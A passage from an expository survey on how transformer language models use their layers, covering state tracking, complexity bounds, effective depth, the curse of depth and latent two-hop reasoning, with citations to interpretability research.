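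The vectors at different positions have a common format because every position passes through the same parameters. A feature that a layer writes at one word can therefore have the same meaning when an attention head at another word reads it. Programs that run these models keep the keys and values of all earlier positions in memory, since they will not change. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) calculate how many values are involved for Llama 3 70B, an openly available model. By the 101st token, the model draws on 64,000 stored values: 8 for each of 80 layers and 100 earlier positions. Each value consists of 128 numbers, which makes about 8 million numbers in total. If a different model takes over the conversation, it has to compute its own keys and values from the text, because it can't use the first model's.

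Much of what a position stores may have little to do with its own word. Luger and colleagues found an example in a text about a trip to Zambia. One head copied a "Zambian" feature from "chikumbuso", the name of a Zambian charity, to the word "a" in an unrelated phrase. At "Ivory", in a mention of Ivory Coast, a later head put a weight of 0.87 on that "a". This later head responds to places that do not belong together. When the researchers changed "Ivory Coast" to "Zambia", the weight fell to 0.08. When they replaced "Ivory Coast" with 51 other African countries, the median weight was 0.27.

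Later positions can depend on information stored at one particular earlier position. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing them and adding a feature for "green" affected the last word only when the researchers did this at the line break, and not at the words after it, so later positions must have fetched the rhyme from there. The example doesn't establish how often this happens, since the researchers found such features in only about half of the poems they examined, and their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

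Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, provide a more complete account of how a model retrieves scattered facts. Their stories follow a fixed pattern. Bob fills a bottle with beer, Carla fills a cup with coffee, neither sees what the other does, and the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. They traced the answer through the 80 layers of Llama 3 70B:

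1. In layers 20 to 34, the vectors at the names and containers hold labels that mean "first" or "second", by order of mention.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the vector at each drink holds the labels of its person and container, along with a label of its own.
3. The last token of the prompt receives the labels for Carla and the cup. Attention matches these with the labels stored at "coffee" and brings back only that drink's label, "second".
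4. Between layers 52 and 56, attention uses this label to fetch the word "coffee" itself.

The researchers tested the last two steps by replacing the final token's vector with the one from another story, which had different drinks and whose right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. When they replaced it after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they replaced it between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. The vector at that stage represented "the first drink" rather than a particular drink, and the first drink in the original story was beer. The model had already answered all 80 cases correctly before the replacement, and the stories are very simple. Prakash and colleagues found evidence of the same mechanism in a smaller and a larger model.

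A model that works in this way can combine facts from different places without gathering them into one vector. But nothing in the architecture forces its readings of different positions to agree. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) gives an example in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash is told that Fred takes the day off, pulls out his fishing pole and drives to the bank. When asked about footwear, the model assumed a river bank, but when asked next whether Fred would find a cash machine there, it said this was highly likely.

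Mozer and colleagues explain the reversal with an experiment on a smaller Google model, Gemma 2 9B. In the lower layers, the vector at "bank" mixed both meanings, and the river meaning became dominant only in higher layers. The lower layers at later words had access only to the mixed version, so they could begin computing an answer about money before the river meaning became available. Newer models make this mistake much less often, although the paths between their layers are the same.

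## Tracking a changing situation with a fixed number of layers

Suppose five boxes hold an apple, a book, a clock, a drum and an egg. A text gives four instructions and then asks where the book is.

| Step | Instruction | Box 1 | Box 2 | Box 3 | Box 4 | Box 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (start) | apple | book | clock | drum | egg |
| 1 | swap boxes 1 and 2 | book | apple | clock | drum | egg |
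| 2 | swap boxes 2 and 3 | book | clock | apple | drum | egg |
| 3 | swap boxes 1 and 3 | apple | clock | book | drum | egg |
| 4 | swap boxes 3 and 5 | apple | clock | egg | drum | book |

The answer is box 5. None of the instructions mentions the book, so an attention head can't find the answer by looking for the word. What "swap boxes 3 and 5" does to the book depends on where the earlier swaps have put it. Keeping up with changes like these is known as state tracking. If sₜ is the arrangement after step t and xₜ is the instruction at that step, the task is to compute

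sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ)

again and again. This is a demanding test of the idea that a transformer maintains a model of the situation it reads about. A vector can use only results from lower layers, so a network that applied the swaps one at a time would need at least one new layer for each. As Mozer and colleagues describe it, the record of the situation moves up the stack with every update until it runs out of layers. A 48-layer model would get through about 48 swaps, however long the text.

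### Merging updates in a tree

A network can combine the swaps in pairs instead of applying them one at a time. Steps 1 and 2 together move the contents of box 1 to box 3, those of box 2 to box 1 and those of box 3 to box 2, whatever the boxes contain. Steps 3 and 4 together move box 1's contents to box 5, box 3's to box 1 and box 5's to box 3. The network can work out both combinations at the same time, at different positions in the text. A later layer then joins the two results, which take the book from box 2 to box 1 and then to box 5. Four swaps take two rounds of merging, eight take three, and 1,024 take ten.

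Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022) proved in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* that transformers can track the state of any finite automaton, meaning any system with a limited number of states and a fixed rule for moving between them. The number of layers needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. They call a solution a shortcut if it uses far fewer layers than steps.

Some systems have even shorter shortcuts. If a light starts off, it is on after any odd number of switch presses. One attention head that weights all positions equally can measure what fraction of the instructions were presses, and the feed-forward step can work out from this whether the number of presses is odd. A single layer is therefore enough, however many presses there are. Liu and colleagues used a 1965 theorem from algebra to show that a fixed number of layers suffices whenever a system breaks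 down into counters of this kind and memory cells that later instructions overwrite. Rearrangements of three or four objects break down this way, but not rearrangements of five.

### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Whether some other trick could work for five objects depends on an unsolved problem about circuits. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, showed that a family of circuits can compute anything a transformer computes in one forward pass. Each gate in these circuits checks whether at least, or at most, k of its inputs are on. The number of gates may grow with the length of the text, at most polynomially, but the longest path through the circuit stays the same length. The problems that such circuits can solve form a class called TC⁰.

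In another class, NC¹, each gate has at most two inputs, but the longest path may grow with the logarithm of the input length. A result from 1986 shows that tracking rearrangements of five objects is as hard as any problem in NC¹. If a transformer with a fixed number of layers could do this perfectly at every length, TC⁰ and NC¹ would be the same class. Complexity theorists widely believe they differ, but nobody has proved it.

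Merrill and Sabharwal assume that the number of bits used to store each number inside the network grows no faster than the logarithm of the text's length. This is generous, since real models use a constant 16 or 32 bits. More importantly, the bound concerns exact answers on arbitrarily long inputs. It doesn't rule out a transformer that tracks five objects correctly through every text of practical length. It also no longer applies once a model reads its own output.

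*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) shows how closely this bound fits. If TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, idealised transformers with logarithmic precision can track exactly those systems that break down into counters and overwritable memory. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) credits Chen and colleagues (2024) with the first bound free of unproved assumptions for transformers that have several layers and read from left to right. That bound depends on the product of the number of heads, the vector length and the precision, much like the limit on looking up professions in a single layer.

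Merrill and Sabharwal suspect that the weakness comes from the parallel processing that makes transformers fast to train, and that any equally parallel design would share it. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) supports this with a rival type of network, the state-space model, which is built to carry a state from one token to the next. Common versions of these models also stay within TC⁰, so they can't follow chess moves in certain notations, evaluate code or track entities through a long narrative in the general case. A small change to the design removes the limit.

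### How far a given depth reaches

For texts of limited length, the useful question is how many layers a model needs. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers are enough to track any finite automaton through n tokens, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for about 64 updates and 80 layers for about 262,000. A looped transformer, which applies the same layers repeatedly, can even use one set of parameters for every length.

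The proof shows that suitable parameters exist, but not that training will find them. The researchers therefore trained ordinary transformers on 100 million sequences of rearrangements of five objects and recorded how many rearrangements each model could track with at least 95 percent accuracy. In the best runs, doubling that number took about 4.8 extra layers, close to the 4 in the formula. Making the vectors longer helped far less. According to the fitted trend, a six-layer model with vectors of 512 numbers would track about 23 rearrangements, and doubling the vectors to 1,024 numbers would add only about 7.

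### What trained networks learn to do

In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) looked inside networks to find out which method they use. They generated a million sequences of 100 rearrangements each, for three objects and for five. They trained small language models, most often a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, to give the arrangement after every step.

The researchers considered four methods a network might use: applying the rearrangements in order, solving the whole sequence in a fixed number of layers, merging neighbouring rearrangements in a tree, or combining a tree with a rule of thumb based on parity. Parity is whether an arrangement takes an even or odd number of swaps to reach, which is the same whichever swaps are used. A network that works out the parity can rule out 60 of the 120 arrangements of five objects without tracking any individual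 object.

To tell the methods apart, the researchers changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, which changed the right answer. At one layer, they then restored the original vectors for every position up to some point in the text and checked whether the original answer returned. If a network works in order, the effect of the first rearrangement moves along the text by one position per layer. If it works as a tree, the distance grows exponentially with the number of layers, because every merge doubles the stretch of text that a vector covers. The researchers also trained probes to read the arrangement at each layer. The probes' accuracy should rise by equal amounts from layer to layer if the network works in order, and double with each layer if it works as a tree.

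Both tests indicated that some networks used a tree and others combined a tree with parity. Sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which method a network learned. Li, Guo and Andreas found no sign that any network worked through the rearrangements in order, or that any used a fixed number of layers for the whole job, even with three objects, where theory allows it. The networks that used parity had early attention heads, absent in the others, that read almost exclusively from odd rearrangements. The researchers caution that matching a method's expected pattern does not prove that a network uses exactly that method.

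Networks of both kinds were accurate up to about the length of their training sequences and then failed abruptly. In those that used parity, the arrangement went wrong before the parity did. Pure-tree networks usually stayed accurate at greater lengths. When the researchers lengthened the training sequences in stages, pure-tree networks trained on only 25 steps could also handle 50, but networks that used parity could not.

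A tree produces the right arrangement without first computing the arrangements before it. After the first merge in the example, the vector at step 4 represents "box 1 to box 5, box 3 to box 1, box 5 to box 3", which doesn't yet include the book's location. A probe could not recover the location from that vector, even though the network would go on to reach the correct answer. These networks compute the situation without keeping a running record that each instruction updates.

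This makes transformers more fragile than networks that carry a state forward. Liu and colleagues trained transformers of up to 16 layers on 19 automata, and the best run on each exceeded 99 percent accuracy on sequences of 100 steps. On the light-switch problem, however, accuracy fell when presses became rarer or more common than in training. They attribute the drop to the transformer counting presses, since those totals were rare in training. An LSTM, an older type of network that updates a single state at each token, remained perfectly accurate.

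Transformers also need training data that shows intermediate states frequently. When Liu and colleagues showed the arrangement at only a few steps, transformers often failed to learn the five-object task, while LSTMs still succeeded. *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (2026) similarly reports that transformers learned to track shuffled variables in records of Python sessions only when the records showed the variables' values very frequently. Ordinary prose rarely lists the whole situation after each sentence, so experiments whose training data does may overstate how easily a language model learns to track a changing situation.

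### Objects in ordinary sentences

Li, Guo and Andreas leave open whether language models use the same methods on natural language. In *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied models with no special training for the task. Each text describes the contents of seven boxes, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" and "Remove the jar from Box 2". The model must then complete a sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

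In CodeLlama-13B, a model trained heavily on computer code, probes at the last word identified with nearly 90 percent accuracy which of the objects mentioned were in the box in question. Probes for the location of every object mentioned were right less than 30 percent of the time. Successive layers also showed no sign of working through the changes in order. The model apparently gathered the relevant information only once the question was clear.

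Tang and colleagues found that the model handled "remove" by marking the object as gone, regardless of the box. This works as long as each object is in only one place and the instructions make sense. They therefore wrote texts in which a hat is in box 3 but the instruction is to remove it from box 0. CodeLlama-13B wrongly dropped the hat from box 3 in 84 percent of such cases, and the larger Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 percent. When an object was removed and later put into another box, the smaller model left it out 62 percent of the time and the larger one only 1 percent.

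The failures show that a model can answer the usual version of this test correctly with a much cruder method than keeping a record of seven boxes. But the texts name each object that moves, while the swap instructions do not. Tang and colleagues suspect that naming the objects reduces a model's need to track the situation step by step.

### Writing the state down

With chain of thought, a transformer can carry a state forward. The model writes out the new arrangement after each swap, and the next forward pass takes it as input at the bottom layer, so each pass has to apply only one swap. Five objects have 120 possible arrangements, which take about 7 bits to record, so a single token could hold the state.

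In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) describe the gain from chain of thought in terms of computations that must happen one after another. The number of layers limits how many of these a model can perform without chain of thought, but writing T steps lets it perform T. In their experiments, transformers that had to answer immediately needed very many layers to combine rearrangements, or failed. Those that wrote out intermediate results succeeded once they had more than a small minimum number of layers.

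The problems a transformer can solve depend on how many intermediate steps it writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that a transformer can simulate any finite automaton if it writes a number of steps proportional to the input length. If the number of steps can grow as any polynomial in the input length, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. Both results assume idealised attention and a small change to how the network rescales its vectors. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) point out that a model remains within TC⁰ if its steps grow only with the logarithm of the input length. That is too few steps for tracking, although adding layers at the same rate is enough.

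A transformer trained to write out its states also works differently inside. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, studied this using the 60 arrangements of five objects that take an even number of swaps to reach. At each step, the model combines the last arrangement it wrote with the next rearrangement in the input. Of the 3,600 possible combinations, 60 lead to any given result. Most units in a late feed-forward step each responded to combinations that share a result. Histories that ended in the same arrangement activated nearly the same units, while histories that ended differently activated different ones.

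This is the consistency that an integrated world model requires, and it accompanied better generalisation. The model became almost perfect on sequences 100 times as long as its number of layers. It also handled mixtures of rearrangements that had never occurred together in training, where an LSTM failed. However, part of its world model is the text it writes, because it relies on the arrangement it has just written to make the next update.

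The limits on one forward pass do not apply to a system that can run thousands of passes and read what it wrote in earlier ones. Systems that reason this way can contribute to research mathematics. Two proofs in *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* depend on numerical constructions that the researchers developed interactively with Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. One construction lets a restricted type of state-carrying network determine whether a sequence has an even length. An earlier theorem that seemed to rule this out assumed arithmetic without rounding.

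Such systems can still fail on long lists of simple updates. The same paper includes tests of Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6. All four did well when each instruction gave a variable a new fixed value. When instructions added to a variable's current value or swapped two variables, the models' accuracy fell to chance once inputs reached between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens.

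A model may also fail to use what it has written down. Mozer and colleagues asked a reasoning version of Gemini 3 to think of a number and answer "higher", "lower" or "you got it" to each guess. The model chose 42 in its written reasoning but answered "lower" when the user guessed 42. They also object to relying on chain of thought for inferences that people make without noticing, such as which kind of bank a man with a fishing pole is driving to. In their view, a model should make these inferences within its layers and keep the results available for the words that follow.

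## How much of their depth trained language models use

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a transformer can perform in one forward pass, but a trained model need not use them all. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared 132 openly available models and found that deeper models tended to score higher on benchmarks, even after accounting for width. The extra layers could help by computing new results from those of earlier layers, which a shallower model has no room to do, or by dividing the same work into smaller steps.

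Csordás and colleagues looked for signs of the first in Llama 3.1 70B, an 80-layer model from Meta, and repeated the main tests on other Llama models and on Alibaba's Qwen 3 models. Most of their results are based on only ten random examples from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems.

### A change near the middle

The simplest measure of a layer's contribution is the length of the vector it adds to the residual stream, divided by the length of the stream. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network and then dropped sharply, especially for the attention steps. It rose again only in the last few layers.

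The direction of the updates changed at the same point. An update that points the same way as the stream strengthens its contents, an opposite one erases some of them, and one at right angles adds something new. Layers near the bottom strengthened the stream, most layers in the rest of the first half tended to erase from it, and layers from about the middle onwards strengthened it again. This measure can miss new information, because a layer that erases and writes at the same time may register only as erasing.

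To find out which layers depend on each other, the researchers skipped one layer at a time and measured how much this changed what each later layer added. They took the largest change at any position in any prompt, so that a layer that matters only occasionally would still count. Skipping a layer in the first half considerably changed what later layers added, while skipping one in the second half had little effect on them. Both changed the prediction for the current token by about the same amount. The late layers therefore matter to the prediction but work largely independently of each other.

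The contrast was starker when the researchers skipped a layer only up to some point in the text and measured the effect on the tokens after that point. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network then made almost no difference, except for a few layers at the very top. The architecture alone doesn't explain this, because layer 50's output at one token can reach 30 more layers at every later token, and the test examined each of those layers separately.

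The logit lens gave similar evidence. From about the middle of the network, its predictions quickly approached the model's final ones, and its five most likely tokens began to overlap with the model's. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half of the network mostly adjusts the probabilities for the next token and computes little that later tokens reuse.

They also found exceptions in a finer test, in which they removed one layer's contribution from the input of a single later layer without letting the change spread further. In scattered pairs of layers, some of them far apart, the later layer relied heavily on the earlier one. Some of these links ran between tokens, as in an induction head. Composition therefore does occur at particular places in the network, even where layers look independent overall.

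The split between the halves is weaker in Qwen 3, and the 32-billion-parameter version uses all its layers. Up to about layer 40, its layers seem to gather information without building on each other's results from earlier tokens, and a single layer then combines most of it. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the skipping test to models trained on protein sequences and finds the same split between the halves, which becomes stronger as the models get larger.

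### The curse of depth

Part of the explanation is geometric. In nearly all current models, each attention or feed-forward step takes as input a copy of the residual stream vector rescaled to a standard length, an arrangement called pre-norm. The size of the step's output therefore doesn't depend on the length of the original vector. But the model adds this output to the unscaled vector, which keeps growing, so each new update is a smaller share of the total.

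Suppose a token's vector starts with length 1, and every layer adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to the starting vector and all earlier additions. The token's vector then has length √l when it enters layer l, by Pythagoras' theorem.

| Layer | Length of the stream it receives | Update as a share of that length | Change in the stream's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 45° |
| 4 | 2 | 0.50 | 27° |
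| 16 | 4 | 0.25 | 14° |
| 64 | 8 | 0.125 | 7° |

Layer 64 adds exactly as much to the vector as layer 1 but turns it by only 7 degrees. The next layer rescales its input, so it responds almost entirely to the vector's direction. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (2020) gives the same arithmetic for image-recognition networks, in which block l adds only 1/(l + 1) of the variance.

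Training could offset this by making later layers write longer vectors. Csordás and colleagues point out that most training methods discourage it, because they penalise large parameters. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) shows that the variance of the residual stream builds up with depth, while the variance of individual updates grows only moderately.

The name "curse of depth" comes from *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025). The researchers removed single layers from Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen 3 models and tested the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. Removing a layer after the 18th often had little effect on the score. To check the cause, they trained two small models that differed only in where the rescaling happens. In the pre-norm model, removing a layer after the first usually had almost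 no effect. The other model, which rescales the stream itself after each addition, depended on its deep layers and could lose early ones with little effect.

In an experiment in *LayerRoPE* (2026), ordinary pre-norm models stopped improving with added depth beyond 256 layers and got worse at 512.

The growing stream can be only part of the explanation. In the illustration, an update's share falls gently, from 0.18 at layer 30 to 0.14 at layer 50, whereas Csordás and colleagues found a sharp drop together with a change of direction. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) also tested Sun and colleagues' remedy, which shrinks the rescaled copies in deeper layers. By their measures, a model with this remedy used its later layers even less than an ordinary model did. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters reached its final accuracy on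 a small reasoning task by layer 18, while models that had gained their layers gradually during training kept improving up to the last layer. How much of its depth a model uses evidently depends on how it is trained as well as on how its layers connect.

Researchers have also cited the similarity of neighbouring layers' vectors as a sign of idle layers, and this evidence is weaker than it looks. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, define a score that equals the number of layers, L, if the vectors at different layers are unrelated, and 1 if they are all alike. They show that even when every layer adds something unrelated to all the other updates, the score is only

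2L / (L + 1)

which is below 2 for any number of layers. Each vector contains everything the earlier layers wrote, so neighbouring vectors are bound to be similar. Of the 16 models they measured, 15 scored lower still, largely because their updates resembled each other. A score of 1.5 for a 64-layer model doesn't mean that it could manage with two layers.

### Early guesses and late decisions

If the second half of a network only adjusts the next prediction, the size of those adjustments matters. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026) followed predictions through four models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used a tuned lens, a version of the logit lens with a small trained correction for each layer.

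At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens, such as "the" or "of", more than 75 percent of the time, compared with about a third of the time at the last layer. By the last layer, the model had changed about 80 percent of these early predictions. Gupta and colleagues call this pattern "guess-then-refine". Early layers have little context available, so a common word is the best guess, and later layers replace it with a word that fits.

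The term "guess" may overstate the evidence. The lens is trained to match the model's final prediction, so when a vector contains little useful information, the lens does best by predicting a common word. The researchers reduced the weight of the most frequent token in the lens's training by a factor of 1,000, and that token still dominated the early layers. This makes a fault in the lens unlikely, but it doesn't establish that the model uses the common word as a provisional answer that later layers correct.

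Some words take more layers to predict than others. Words like "the" first became the top-ranked prediction at around layer 5 on average, while nouns and verbs did so at around layer 20. For facts with a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token emerged at around layer 27 of Pythia-6.9B, the second at around layer 20 and the third at around layer 12. The later tokens needed fewer layers because the earlier ones made them easier to predict.

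On multiple-choice questions, the models first ranked all the permitted answers highest, then chose among them in later layers. Gupta and colleagues confirmed this by taking the vector at the answer position from a task with the answers "positive" and "negative" and putting it into a run on an exam question with the answers A to D. The model still answered with a letter when they did this in the early layers, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in later layers.

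"Refinement" can therefore include deciding the answer to the question. Pruning experiments, which delete layers permanently, support this. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026), removing a single deep layer from a Qwen model, or a single middle layer from a Llama model, often led to errors in sums as simple as (7 + 5) − 6, but harmed the models' summaries of news articles much less. *Demystifying the Roles of LLM Layers in Retrieval, Knowledge, and Reasoning* (2025) likewise reports that shallow layers matter most for retrieval and for judging how likely a text is, while middle and deep layers matter most for reasoning and generating text. Testing only with multiple-choice questions can make the later layers look more dispensable than they are.

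### Harder problems

A model that solves a problem in dependent steps should need more layers when there are more steps. Csordás and colleagues tested this by residual erasure, which replaces the vector of one token at one layer with an uninformative average. If the answer changes, the model still needed that token's information at that depth. If the model worked through a multi-step sum one step at a time, the numbers for later steps should matter up to higher layers, because it can't use them until it has the earlier results. They found instead that all the numbers mattered about equally until the middle of the network and hardly at all after it.

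The researchers then computed a depth score, which is the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later tokens. Using 20 examples for each level of difficulty, they found that the score stayed flat as maths problems became harder and as questions required the model to chain more facts.

A third test compared Qwen 2.5 models with 28 and 48 layers. The researchers trained linear maps to predict the vectors at each layer of the larger model from those at each layer of the smaller one. The predictions were best between layers at the same relative depth, so layer 14 of the smaller model roughly matched layer 24 of the larger one. If the larger model used its extra layers for something new, some of them should have had no good match. It seems instead to spread similar computation over more layers, although the test covered only one pair of models.

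Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated several of these tests on Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They defined effective depth in three ways: the layer where updates switch from erasing to strengthening, the layer where the difference between the logit lens's prediction and the final one falls below half its maximum, and the layer where the lens's five most likely tokens begin to overlap with the final five. The table gives each depth as a share of all layers, for the instruction-tuned versions on a test of everyday language understanding.

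| Measure | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to strengthening | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.69 |
| Difference from final prediction halves | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Likeliest tokens overlap | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The share of its layers that a model uses changes little with model size, and Hu and colleagues found no consistent increase on school or competition maths. Models trained to write long chains of thought didn't use more of their layers either, which suggests that their better reasoning comes from the extra text they write.

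The 32-billion-parameter model uses either 69 or 97 percent of its layers, depending on the definition. One model's effective depth by the second measure was 20 layers on one task, 24 on another and 1 on a third. The researchers acknowledge that their measures are somewhat unstable. Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026), in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*, use a similar lens-based measure and note that layers beyond the threshold may still change the prediction and that the measure does not detect idle layers in the middle. In measures that score each layer's importance, the first few layers matter so much in almost every design that they can hide differences among the rest, according to *DepthBench* (2026).

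Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) challenge the finding on difficulty most directly, in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*. They argue that Hu and colleagues defined difficulty too loosely and averaged over too many tokens to notice a change. Their own test uses short family stories, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." The model must complete "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's" with a single token. Each story consists only of a chain of two to ten relationships, so its length determines the difficulty.

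In most of the smaller models, correct answers began to appear at the same layer for all chain lengths. In several larger ones, including Llama 3.1 8B, they appeared several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones. The researchers also changed one relationship in a story and then restored the original vector at that word, layer by layer. In longer stories, information about the relationship generally began spreading to other words at lower layers, so the model had more layers in which to combine it with the rest of the story.

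When Curth and colleagues trained all the parameters of some GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task, the difference became clearer, with answers to longer chains emerging at distinctly higher layers. These models did worse on stories longer than any in their training, perhaps because they had no spare layers left. When the researchers slightly adjusted only the attention steps, the models handled longer stories, but their answers emerged at a similar depth for every length.

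Csordás and colleagues similarly found that small transformers trained from scratch on arithmetic used higher layers for later steps, while further training of a pretrained Llama model changed little. So the architecture allows a model to use more depth for harder problems, but ordinary training on general text seems to produce only a weak version of this.

A flat depth score also doesn't rule out step-by-step computation. If a model combines steps in a tree, as the networks that tracked rearrangements did, doubling the number of steps adds only one round of merging. That might shift the computation by only a few layers, which would be hard to detect in 20 examples.

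### Layers that work only in combination

Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, measured directly how much layers depend on each other. Let gⱼ(h) be what layer j adds when it reads the vector h. If layer i runs first, layer j reads h + gᵢ(h) instead. The part of layer j's update that exists only because layer i ran is

U = gⱼ(h + gᵢ(h)) − gⱼ(h)

Suppose layer 9 adds (3, 1) when layer 8 runs and (2, 1) when layer 8 is skipped. Then the difference U is (1, 0), which is about 0.32 times the length of layer 9's actual update. If every layer re-weighted the context independently of the others, U would be zero.

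The same idea extends to longer runs of layers. For three layers, Kim and Lim subtract everything that any one or two of them can produce, which leaves only what requires all three. They followed this quantity through the training of seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. For pairs of neighbouring layers, it started at between 0.30 and 0.43 of the later layer's update and rose to between 0.52 and 0.80. For runs of six layers, it was almost absent at first. It then rose from 0.02 to 1.40 in Pythia-6.9B, and from 0.03 to 0.37 in Amber-7B. (The quantity is not strictly a fraction and can exceed 1, because the parts of an update can partly cancel out.)

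Deleting this joint contribution from the stream harmed predictions more than deleting a random vector of the same length in all 35 comparisons. In the largest models, it did more than a hundred times as much harm. Training thus makes the models' layers more dependent on each other, and their predictions rely on this joint contribution. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, the dependence became concentrated in a band of layers shortly after the first few. Csordás and colleagues also found the strongest dependence in the first half of the network. However, Kim and Lim tested only neighbouring layers and would have missed links between distant ones.

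These measurements rule out the idea that the layers only re-weight the context, at least in the first half of the network. They are also evidence against an internal model of the situation that keeps growing through all the layers. In that case, the upper layers' computation at one word would have to affect how later words are processed, and in most of the models tested it barely does. Any record of the situation that can be used in processing later words would have to be largely complete by about the middle layer.

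Prakash and colleagues traced the story of Carla and the coffee through Llama 3 70B, and their results partly fit this pattern. The words of the story held their labels before the middle of the network, but the last token retrieved the word "coffee" only well after the middle. Earlier tokens therefore do not always stop mattering at the middle, and a test on ten maths problems could easily miss such a late lookup.

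If a model must finish state tracking halfway through its layers, it could handle far fewer updates to a situation. By Merrill and Sabharwal's formula, 40 layers are enough for only 256 updates, compared with about 262,000 for 80 layers.

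## Whether stored facts can be combined in one pass

Answering a two-hop question requires chaining two stored facts. For example, to answer "Who is the spouse of the performer of 'Imagine'?", a model needs to know that John Lennon performed the song and that he was married to Yoko Ono. Lennon is the linking entity because he appears in both facts, but the question doesn't name him. Language models can usually answer such questions when they write out the first step, but often fail when they have to answer at once, as Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) describe in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*.

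This directly tests whether a model's knowledge is integrated. If it is, the model should be able to use its stored facts about Lennon whether the prompt names him or the model's own layers identify him.

In the question about the profession of John's mother, attention could retrieve both facts from the prompt. To name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", the model has to recall both facts from its parameters. In the expected circuit, lower layers combine "performer" and "Imagine" and add a representation of Lennon to the residual stream, which upper layers then use to look up his spouse. A forward pass never returns to a lower layer, so if a model stores the marriage only in layer 10 and doesn't identify Lennon until layer 20, it can't use the marriage in that pass.

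### A traced case, and the problem of shortcuts

Lindsey and colleagues found this circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to make "Austin" likely. The researchers then suppressed the Texas features and activated features for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento", so its answer depended on a state that the prompt never named.

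The same trace also showed a shortcut that bypassed Texas. Dallas and Austin often occur in the same texts, so a model can associate them without working out which state Dallas is in. This makes success on real two-hop questions hard to interpret. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model may have seen "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" together many times, or may guess a common host. They therefore excluded questions whose first and last items might have appeared together in training. Balesni and colleagues conclude from this work that memorised answers explain much, but not all, of the success on real questions.

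Balesni and colleagues avoided the problem by inventing facts. They fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on 693 pairs of linked facts such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". The training data also included the two-hop question and its answer for 450 of the pairs, but only the two separate facts for the other 243. The models recalled these facts and could usually combine them if they first wrote down the spouse's name. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy was no better than chance.

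Facts being stored in the wrong order across layers could not fully explain the failure. If each fact were in a single random layer, the first fact would be in an earlier layer than the second about half the time. Balesni and colleagues also forced this order in Llama 3 8B by training only layers 0 to 12 on the first facts and only layers 12 to 24 on the second, but the model still performed close to chance.

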